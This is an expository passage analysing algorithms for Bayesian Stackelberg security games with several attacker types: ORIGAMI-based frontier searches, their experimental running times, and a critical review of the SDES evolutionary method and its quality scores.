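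Until recently, this would have been a reason to doubt that a fast method exists. In March 2026, *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) said that decades of work had produced no deterministic algorithm that runs in less than exponential time. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites one that OpenAI released that September, which runs in quasipolynomial time, only moderately slower than polynomial. In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) presented a polynomial-time algorithm for games with a fixed number of positions where chance decides the move. This includes ordinary mean payoff games, which have no such positions.

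A constrained subproblem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any number of attacker types if, for each type, a guard lowers the payoff equally at every target. Real targets seldom satisfy this condition. When a guard makes more difference at one target than at another, the inequality also multiplies c₁ and c₂ by constants, such as the one half in the example of the two gates. Neither the results on mean payoff games nor the hardness proof for weighted sums directly covers such inequalities.

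## What the experiments of 2012 and 2014 found: targets are cheap, attacker types are not

In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, each subproblem was fairly quick to solve, and the running time depended mostly on how many subproblems the search had to solve. That number grows exponentially with the number of attacker types, whereas extra targets mainly make each subproblem somewhat slower. Nobody has ruled out that a single subproblem becomes hard as attacker types are added.

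The 2012 conference paper and the 2014 journal article use the same kind of test game. Payoffs are random whole numbers. If the attacked target is covered, the defender gets between 1 and 10 and the attacker gets between −10 and −1. If it is uncovered, these ranges are swapped. By default, a game has three attacker types, 25 targets and one guard for every five targets, and the search uses ε = 1 and α = 0.001. Each result is the time needed to trace the whole frontier, averaged over 30 games, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per game.

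### More targets

Brown and colleagues speed up the exact method in two ways. The first relies on the fact that raising a minimum can never improve the defender's best payoff against type 1, so the payoff from the previous subproblem is a ceiling for the next. The second is the lower limit on each target's coverage that ORIGAMI-M provides. In games with 25 to 100 targets, the ceiling cut the average running time by 36%, the lower limits cut it by 70%, and the two together cut it by 82%. ORIGAMI-A, which needs no MILP, cut it by 97%. These are the times for 100 targets:

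| Method | Time to trace the frontier |
|---|---|
| Plain MILP | 229.61 seconds |
| MILP with both improvements | 27.36 seconds |
| ORIGAMI-A | 4.53 seconds |

ORIGAMI-A is this fast with almost no loss in solution quality, since its results can fall short of the optimum by at most 0.001 on payoffs that range from −10 to 10.

The researchers then tested ORIGAMI-A and the improved MILP on games with 200 to 1,000 targets, and ORIGAMI-A's lead grew. Their chart shows it finishing in less than 70 seconds even with 1,000 targets. It had taken 4.53 seconds with 100 targets, so if its running time grew with the square of the number of targets, as the worst case for one repair allows, it would have taken more than 450 seconds with 1,000.

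The journal article also compares the three subroutines that ORIGAMI-A can use to test a set of minimum payoffs. ORIGAMI-M, which enlarges the attack set one target at a time, was the fastest for every number of targets from 200 to 1,000. The binary-search version, ORIGAMI-M-BS, took about 2 seconds longer at each size. DIRECT-MIN-COV, which skips the attack set and computes over every target, fell further behind as the number of targets grew.

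This ranking depends on the number of guards. In games with 400 targets, Brown and colleagues varied the number of guards from 20% to 80% of the number of targets. Below 50%, the order was the same as before. From 50% upwards it reversed, with DIRECT-MIN-COV fastest and ORIGAMI-M slowest. With more guards, the attack sets are larger, so building them one target at a time loses its speed advantage. Binary search was never the fastest method.

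### Why one guard for every five targets is an easy case

All three subroutines took longest when there were guards for about 60% of the targets. Brown and colleagues explain that with few guards the defender can do little, so the frontier has few points. With guards for 80% of the targets, one plan can achieve the best result against every type at once, and the frontier shrinks to a single point. In between, the defender has more trade-offs to trace, and each subproblem takes longer.

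The payoff distribution supports the explanation for 80%. In a game with 400 targets, about 40 have a covered payoff of −1 for any given attacker type, so no plan can push that type's payoff below −1. Averaging the coverage formula over the possible payoffs shows that holding one type to −1 takes about 0.61 guards per target. Holding three types to −1 takes about 0.8, because each target needs enough coverage for whichever type requires the most. With that much coverage, no type can do better than attacking a target with a full-time guard, and at least one of those targets nearly always gives the defender the maximum payoff of 10.

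The default of 20% therefore makes the test games easier than they could be. *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, 2012) points out that most earlier comparisons had the same weakness. They used only 10% to 30% of the guards needed to cover everything, although random games are hardest near 50%. A good algorithm also helped most in the hard games. With 50 targets and 25 guards, the optimal plan gave the defender 5.07 more than a simple rule that spreads guards evenly over the most attractive targets. With very few guards or very many, the simple rule did almost as well.

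### More attacker types

To test the effect of attacker types, Brown and colleagues reduced the games to ten targets and two guards:

| Attacker types | Improved MILP | ORIGAMI-A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | under 5 seconds | under 5 seconds |
| 4 | 126 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 917 seconds | 669 seconds |
| 6 | not finished in 1,800 seconds | not finished in 1,800 seconds |

With three types, ORIGAMI-A could handle 1,000 targets in about a minute, but with six it could not finish a game with ten.

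The average run times for five attacker types are too low, because seven of the 30 games reached the 1,800-second limit with the MILP and six did with ORIGAMI-A. If the averages count each of these games as 1,800 seconds, the 24 games that ORIGAMI-A finished took about 386 seconds on average. The other six would have taken longer than the limit, by an unknown amount. The cut-off also hides some of the difference between the two methods.

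The half-hour limit is arbitrary, and a police force that plans its patrols once a month could let the program run overnight. But going from four attacker types to five multiplied ORIGAMI-A's average time by about 24. At that rate, a 12-hour run, 24 times as long as the limit, would add only one more type. Faster computers also add few types. *Scaling Multi-Objective Security Games Provably via Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reran these methods with the same time limit, and none got beyond eight types, even with only 25 targets.

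### Counting the points

With *n* attacker types, the search has *n* − 1 minimums to vary. If the defender's payoffs range over R units and the minimums rise in steps of ε, each minimum has about R/ε possible values. The number of combinations is then

```
(R / ε)ⁿ⁻¹
```

In the test games, the defender's payoffs lie between −10 and 10, so R is 20:

| Attacker types | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
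| 3 | 100 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 320 billion |

The search doesn't try every combination, because many are impossible and each solution allows it to skip others. For three types and 25 targets, the average frontier had 49 points at ε = 1 and 8,437 at ε = 0.1, compared with 400 and 40,000 combinations. The formula therefore overestimates the size of the frontier but roughly predicts its growth. Reducing ε to a tenth should produce 100 times as many points, and it produced 172 times as many. The growth may have exceeded the prediction because separate branches of the search don't share a common grid, so they can find points less than ε apart.

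The number of targets does not appear in the formula. An extra target adds one coverage probability to calculate in each subproblem, but no extra minimum. The number of targets can still affect which payoffs are achievable, and so how many points the search finds. The model of the Los Angeles metro, with 70 stations and the same share of guards, had 100 points at ε = 1, about twice the average for 25 targets. That is only one game, but it suggests the effect is modest.

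More types also make each subproblem slower, though by much less. ORIGAMI-A runs one binary search per type. With a range of 20 and a tolerance of 0.001, each search takes at most 15 guesses, each a call to ORIGAMI-M. At the average rates of 1.78 and 5.3 repairs per call, a subproblem takes up to about 53 repairs with two types (2 × 15 × 1.78) and about 400 with five (5 × 15 × 5.3), seven or eight times as many. Going from two types to five raises the number of combinations at ε = 1 from 20 to 160,000, an 8,000-fold increase.

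Even a subroutine ten times as fast would not make up for the 24-fold increase between four attacker types and five.

A large frontier is also hard to use. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of plotting the 100 plans for the metro. A chart with one line per plan works best when there are many attacker types, but even 100 lines were too crowded to tell apart. A sheriff with 8,437 plans would need a way to discard most of them before comparing the rest.

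### Pruning and larger steps

The journal article's additional pruning rule shortened the search by about a third with four attacker types and by just over a quarter with five. The rule is useful, but it did not slow the growth in running time as types were added. Adding the fifth type multiplied the running time by about 24 without the rule and by about 25 with it.

Increasing ε has a much greater effect, especially when there are many types. Doubling it from 1 to 2 divides the number of combinations by 4 with three types and by 32 with six. It also makes the frontier coarser, so the closest available plan to the one the defender would have liked best may be up to 2 worse against some types.

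Brown and colleagues measured how much a step of 1 loses in practice by comparing the resulting frontier with a nearly complete one, traced with ε = 0.001. For each game they recorded the largest shortfall at any missed point. This averaged 0.63 in the conference paper and 0.75 in the journal article, below the guaranteed maximum of 1. Both tests used two attacker types, because steps of 0.001 would have taken too long with more. The averages might be different with more types, although the guarantee would still hold.

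Even a coarse frontier gives the defender real alternatives to the single plan obtained by solving a Bayesian game with equal weights. In the conference paper, the largest improvement available against any one type at ε = 1 averaged 1.87 with the MILP and 1.85 with ORIGAMI-A, close to the journal article's 1.81. Reducing ε to 0.1 increased the conference paper's figures by less than 12%, so the first few dozen points provide most of the available improvement.

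### Similar attackers

In the games described so far, each type's payoffs are independent of the others', but real attackers may agree about which targets are attractive. To model this, Brown and colleagues took a single game and, for each attacker type, redrew every payoff from a bell curve centred on its original value, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0, all types are identical and the frontier is a single point, however many types there are.

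Similarity between attackers had little effect on the search time with three or four types. With five, the average time was 32 seconds at σ = 0.25 and 1,363 seconds at σ = 2. In the journal article's tests, the search could not finish with six types once σ was above 1, or with seven once it was above 0.5. The search can therefore handle many more types only if the attackers are very similar. When payoffs run from −10 to 10, σ = 2 is only a moderate difference, but it removed nearly all the benefit of similarity.

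The conference paper included independent payoffs in the same test, and with five types the search ran out of time. The average of 669 seconds for five types is for ten targets, whereas the similarity test apparently used the default of 25, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. If so, adding targets adds little running time only while there are few attacker types. Extra targets add work to each subproblem, and this matters more when the search has to solve thousands of them.

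In another experiment, Brown and colleagues used four attacker types, making some similar and leaving the rest independent. When the similar types were exact copies, the search was slowest with all four types independent, as one would expect, since they then have the least in common. But at σ = 1 and σ = 2, it was slowest with three similar types and one independent type. The frontiers in these games also had the most points, so the extra time came from finding additional solutions.

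Brown and colleagues suggest that this combination may allow more trade-offs than four unrelated types do, but they don't test the idea. The way they generated the games might also explain the result. Payoffs drawn from a bell curve are fractional, while the independent types apparently kept their whole-number payoffs, which often tie exactly. Changing the number of similar types therefore also changed the number of ties. Drawing all the payoffs from continuous distributions would separate the two explanations.

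### What random payoffs leave out

Unrealistic defender payoffs don't affect ORIGAMI's speed against a single attacker. But with several attacker types, the defender's payoffs determine when a repair can stop and how many points the frontier has, so unrealistic payoffs could distort all the running times above.

Large random games are also unusually easy for the defender. In a test game with 100 targets, each attacker type has about ten targets with the highest possible uncovered payoff of 10. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, it attacks the one where the defender loses least. Even with no guards, the defender therefore loses only about 1.6 on average, although the average loss at an unguarded target is 5.5. Adding targets makes it more likely that one of the most attractive to the attacker matters little to the defender. Real networks probably contain few such targets, since a station where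 an attack would kill many people is likely to attract terrorists for that reason.

*GUARD* provides some evidence of this for games with one attacker. It proves that if losses are random, the expected loss of a defender with one guard shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* as the number of targets, *T*, grows. It also compares random games with models based on public data. In a model of power, medical and other public facilities in Manhattan's Chinatown, the best plan guards 11 targets and gives the defender a payoff of −0.429. When the target values are random numbers from the same range, the best plan guards 7.5 targets on average and gives −0.214. If the same happens with several attacker types, ORIGAMI-M would need larger attack sets for a real network than in the tests with 1,000 targets, and would take longer.

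The tests also don't include attackers with opposite preferences, such as fare evaders who prefer crowded stations and thieves who prefer quiet ones. Independent payoffs produce this pattern only by chance, and payoffs copied from a single game almost never produce it. The frontier for such attackers could well have more points than the frontiers in the experiments.

Testing this would require payoffs estimated from real incidents, and transit police are one possible source. *Security Games in the Field*, by Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, reports field results from software that schedules patrols on a transit system against fare evasion, crime and terrorism. Records from such patrols could show where fare evaders and thieves go, but they would show much less about terrorists.

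## Since 2023: searching over attack-set sizes to handle more attacker types

The 2012 and 2014 methods slow down with each extra attacker type because they search until they have covered the whole frontier. Wu and colleagues' method, SDES (Space Discretization based Evolutionary Search), instead fixes in advance how many plans the computer will examine. It can produce a set of plans for 20 attacker types and 100 targets within half an hour, but it does not guarantee how close those plans are to the frontier. It also relies on the order in which targets enter the attack set, and that order is certain only when there is a single attacker.

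### Why evolution struggles with coverage probabilities

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation it combines and randomly alters them to make new ones, then keeps the best. A single run can produce many different compromises, so these algorithms are a natural choice for problems with several objectives.

They work best when a small change to a candidate has a small effect on its score. Wu and colleagues work out what a small change in coverage at one target does to an attacker type's attack set:

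- If the target is outside the attack set, nothing happens.
- If it is in the set and gets more coverage, it drops out.
- If it is in the set and gets less coverage, it becomes the only member.

When guards are scarce, most targets are outside the attack set, so most changes in coverage don't affect the defender's payoff, but some make it change abruptly. In the earlier game with one guard and four targets, moving 0.02 of coverage from target 3 to target 2 lowers the defender's payoff from −1.2 to −7.24. Wu and colleagues call the payoff a step function, though it also rises gradually with coverage at the attacked target. A search that follows these gradual increases soon reaches a sudden drop.

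### One whole number per attacker type

SDES searches over the sizes of the attack sets. With one attacker, targets join the set in descending order of their uncovered payoff, so the size determines which targets are in it. The coverage formula then gives a plan. With *n* attacker types, SDES encodes a plan as *n* whole numbers, one for each type's attack set. For 20 types and 100 targets, it searches over 20 whole numbers instead of 100 probabilities. The largest size it needs to try for each type is the size the defender could reach by using every guard against that type alone.

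Take the earlier game with one guard, four targets and attacker types A and B. Type A's order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and type B's is 3, 4, 2, 1. One guard is enough to bring three targets into either type's attack set, so there are only nine codes. The code (3, 2) stands for targets 1, 2 and 3 for type A and targets 3 and 4 for type B. Setting each type's payoff level to the uncovered payoff of the last target in its set gives these coverages:

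| Target | Coverage needed for type A | Coverage needed for type B | Coverage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | not in set | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | not in set | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | not in set | 0 | 0 |

The two types need different coverage at target 3. As before, coverage of 0.2 there moves type B to target 4 and raises the defender's payoff against type B from −8 to −4. The payoff against type A is −3 either way.

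### Evolving, rebuilding and refining

SDES then evolves the codes with NSGA-III, a general-purpose algorithm for problems with many objectives that Kalyanmoy Deb and Himanshu Jain published in 2014. NSGA-III sorts parents and offspring into layers. The top layer contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the next layer those that only the top layer dominates, and so on. NSGA-III fills the next generation layer by layer, starting from the top. When a layer is too large for the remaining places, it gives priority to candidates in directions that have few members so far. SDES spreads these directions evenly over the possible trade-offs to keep the population from clustering in one part of the frontier.

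To score a code, SDES must convert it back into coverage. Each of the *T* targets could take the amount needed for any of *n* types, giving up to *n*ᵀ combinations, so SDES sets the coverage one target at a time. Before the search starts, it computes the best plan against each type alone and records which target that type would strike. It then tries to reproduce those strikes by choosing, at each target, the coverage that best keeps the target in the attack sets of the types meant to strike it and out of the other types' attack sets.

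In the example, type A is meant to strike target 2 and type B target 3. Coverage of 0.2 at target 3 keeps that target in type B's attack set and removes it from type A's, as intended. The printed pseudocode appears to keep a different count, which would select zero here, so a programmer would do better to follow the description. If the total exceeds *m* guards, SDES rejects the code.

The last stage, refinement, runs once after the evolution finishes. It uses an adapted version of MIN-COV, the subroutine that removes excess coverage in ORIGAMI-M. For each plan, it looks for a way to get the same payoffs with less coverage, then tries to use the spare coverage. The plan in the table leaves a quarter of a guard unused. Assigning it to targets 1 and 2 would raise the defender's payoff against type A from −3 to −1.33 without changing the payoff against type B.

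### Twenty attacker types in half an hour

Wu and colleagues tested SDES on the same kind of random game as Brown and colleagues, with one guard for every five targets and a limit of 30 minutes. They used a population of 400 for 300 generations, or 50 for 50 generations with three attacker types, and repeated each experiment 30 times. The table shows the largest number of targets that each approach could handle:

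| Attacker types | SDES | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 |
| 7 | 200 | 50 |
| 8 | 200 | 25 |
| 9 to 18 | 200 | none |
| 19 to 20 | 100 | none |

The paper's tables disagree in three cases about which of the older methods finished, but this doesn't affect the best older result.

Wu and colleagues describe SDES as the first method whose computation grows linearly with the number of targets or attacker types when the other is fixed. This is true of the time needed to score one code, which is proportional to *n* × *T*. Total running time also grows slowly because the number of codes scored stays the same. A population of 400 over 300 generations allows about 120,000 evaluations, whether there are four attacker types or 20.

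The frontier can grow exponentially with the number of attacker types. By the earlier estimate, a grid with steps of 1 has 160,000 combinations of minimum payoffs with five types and about 5 × 10²⁴ with 20. SDES samples a roughly constant number of plans from the frontier, so the gaps between them can widen with each added type.

Wu and colleagues reply that users don't need thousands of plans, and that ORIGAMI-M runs out of time partly because it produces about 10,000 of them for six types and 50 targets. That is reasonable, since a sheriff's department wouldn't read that many patrol plans, but a short list is useful only if it represents the options well. Wu and colleagues also increased the population from 50 candidates with three types to 1,800 with 12. SDES was still faster than the older methods, but adding about 200 candidates for each additional type doesn't keep up with exponential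 growth.

The older methods reached eight types with 25 targets in these tests, which is odd because Brown and colleagues could not finish six types with only ten targets. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues appear to have used a single random game for each size. The older methods' scores have no spread, and Wu and colleagues attribute some dips in these methods' running times to certain games being easier. If they did use one game per size, the 30 repeats measure how much SDES varies between runs on that game and give little evidence of how it would do on other games of the same size.

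### The quality scores

Wu and colleagues compared the quality of the plans using two standard measures. *Hypervolume* is the volume of payoff space that a set of plans dominates, measured from a fixed bad outcome, so higher is better. *IGD+* is roughly the average shortfall between a reference frontier and the nearest plan found, so lower is better. Nobody knows the true frontier of a random game, so they built the reference by pooling the results of all the methods, including SDES.

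At least one older method finished in 26 of the games. SDES had the best hypervolume in 24 of them and the best IGD+ in 22. It lost only in games with five attacker types, where the older methods were close to their time limit but still finished. With five types and 25 targets, for example, SDES lost to ORIGAMI-A on IGD+, scoring 0.85 against 0.49. With eight types and 25 targets, SDES did better, scoring 0.37 against 0.80. In four of the 26 games, SDES had only one competitor.

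The scores of the older methods are hard to believe, however. At ε = 1 and α = 0.001, ORIGAMI-A guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.001 against the first attacker type and 1 against each of the others. With three types, the combined shortfall, and therefore its average, can be at most about √2, or 1.41. The reported IGD+ for ORIGAMI-A is 1.54 with 50 targets, 1.74 with 75 and 1.52 with 100. Either the program that Wu and colleagues ran didn't meet ORIGAMI-A's guarantee, or the reference frontier contained plans that the guards cannot carry out.

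The differences between the other older methods' scores also suggest programming errors. Wu and colleagues list ORIGAMI-M, ORIGAMI-M-BS and DIRECT-MIN-COV as separate solvers, but they are interchangeable subroutines. There is only one least coverage vector, so correct versions of all three inside the same search would find the same plans and get the same score. With five attacker types and 50 targets, they instead got IGD+ scores of 0.57, 1.23 and 0.64.

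The errors in the journal article's pseudocode could explain this, since they make ORIGAMI-M-BS and MIN-COV miss plans that meet the minimums. MIN-COV's error would harm DIRECT-MIN-COV most, which tries every target. Missing plans would also make the search finish early, because each false report that the minimums can't be met removes a branch. DIRECT-MIN-COV did finish the most games with six to eight types, and it had the worst IGD+ in every one of them.

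The 24 wins out of 26 are therefore weak evidence that SDES finds better plans than a correct ORIGAMI-A would, though none of this shows that its plans are bad. SDES also fell well short of the reference frontier. With eight types and 25 targets, an average run covered about a third of the reference hypervolume. With three types and 50 targets, it covered 46%, and the standard deviation between runs was three quarters of the average. The reference values contain at least one error. For five types with 25 or 50 targets, the printed hypervolume of the pooled frontier is smaller than that of the methods that went into it, which is impossible.

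A further experiment removed parts of SDES, using a game with five attacker types and 50 targets:

| Version | Hypervolume | IGD+ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evolution of coverage probabilities | 368,000 | 1.31 |
| Encoding, with coverage rebuilt at random | 341,000 | 2.45 |
| Encoding, random rebuilding and refinement | 402,000 | 2.39 |
| Encoding and greedy rebuilding | 558,000 | 0.57 |
| Full SDES | 561,000 | 0.50 |

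The encoding alone does worse than plain evolution. Most of the improvement comes from the rule for choosing between the attacker types' conflicting needs at each target. Refinement then adds little, with a gain in hypervolume far smaller than the variation between runs.

### What the code cannot express

In the nine-code example, the code (3, 2) requires target 3 to be in type A's attack set. However, the 0.2 of coverage placed there for type B makes target 3 worth only 3 to type A, while targets 1 and 2 are worth 5, so target 3 drops out of the set. If type B required coverage above 0.3 at target 3, type A would prefer an unguarded target 4, which could then join type A's attack set before target 3. No code represents the resulting set {1, 2, 4}. The order in which targets enter the attack set is reliable with one attacker because targets outside the set have no coverage. With several attackers,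 those targets may have coverage meant for another attacker. ORIGAMI-M handles this by sorting the targets again before each repair.

Many plans can also share one code. In the earlier game with fare evaders and thieves, one guard divides time between Central and Park. In every compromise between the two extreme plans, fare evaders strictly prefer Central and thieves strictly prefer Park, so each attack set contains one target and the code is (1, 1). From this code, SDES builds a plan with no coverage, because a single target needs no coverage to be the most attractive. Refinement would then have to allocate all of the guard's time, and even if it did this well, it would produce only one compromise from a continuous range.

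Wu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the greedy rebuilding. They assume that whenever several types need different coverage at a target, the smallest amount is chosen. They conclude that the defender then gets the ideal payoff against every type at once, meaning the payoff from using all the guards against that type alone. If such a plan existed, it would dominate every plan with different payoffs, so the frontier would be a single point and no search would be needed.

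The two-station example also shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption. The code (2, 2) requires coverage of 0.67 at Central and none at Park for fare evaders, and the reverse for thieves. Choosing the smaller amount at each station leaves both unguarded. The defender then loses 20 to each type, whereas the ideal loss is 3.

The proof wrongly treats two plans as equally good if each attacker strikes the same target under both. The defender's payoff also depends on how well that target is covered. In the game with one guard, four targets and type A alone, type A strikes target 2 under both the best plan and the plan with an attack set of two targets, but the defender gets −1.2 under the best plan and −6 under the other.

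The same group has since published a journal version of the SDES paper, *Provable Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search*, and a successor to SDES called SDES-P. In *A Framework for Evolutionary Large-Scale Multi-Objective Security Games Based on Priority Priors*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025) acknowledge part of the problem. They write that SDES has difficulty reaching the optimal frontier in large games, where the theorem's assumption is harder to satisfy, and that a poor result at one stage carries over to the next.

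SDES-P rebuilds coverage in the opposite direction, starting with more than the guards can provide. It divides the targets into two groups by priority and gradually removes coverage from the higher-priority group until the plan is feasible. It also replaces the refinement stage with a local search that uses the same priorities. Wu, Qian and colleagues report that SDES-P's plans are closer to the frontier and more varied than those of SDES, whether or not the assumption holds.

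The two-station game suggests why this could help. If the starting plan takes the larger amount at each station, it has coverage of 0.67 at both, which in total is a third of a guard too much. Removing that third from either station, or some from each, leaves a compromise on the frontier.

### Plans without an error bound

Brown and colleagues considered evolutionary algorithms in 2012 but rejected them because, they argued, nobody can bound how far the results are from the frontier, and they regarded guarantees of quality as critical in security. Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work on evolutionary methods, partly agree. In *Augmented Decision Spaces for Stackelberg Security Games*, they describe earlier evolutionary solvers for security games as relatively weak in theory because their encodings are built for particular games. Their own method is more general, but it deals with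 one attacker in games that unfold over several time steps, so it doesn't help with many attacker types.

The older methods may still be practical for six to eight attacker types, because Wu and colleagues ran them only with a step of ε = 1. A step of 5 would reduce the grid for eight types from 1.28 billion combinations to 16,384. That is about twice as many as for four types with a step of 1, which ORIGAMI-A handled in 28 seconds with ten targets. The defender would know that the closest available plan was at most 5 worse against any type. This guarantee is loose when payoffs run from −10 to 10, but SDES offers none. With 20 types, even a step of 5 leaves about 270 billion combinations, probably too many for the search to finish.

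The lack of a bound also matters less for the plans that SDES returns than for those it misses, because a known plan's payoff against each attacker type is easy to calculate exactly. ORIGAMI-M could then test how much the plan can be improved. The defender would set the minimums to the plan's own payoffs, raise one of them by, say, 0.5, and check whether any coverage meets them all. If none does, no matter which minimum is raised, then any plan that does 0.5 better against one type must do worse against another.

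For 400 plans and 20 types, this test takes 8,000 calls to ORIGAMI-M. That is far fewer than the 120,000 evaluations in the search, but each call takes longer, and the repair loop occasionally fails to end. The test could show that every plan on the list is close to the frontier, but it could not find a better compromise in a part of the frontier that the search never reached.
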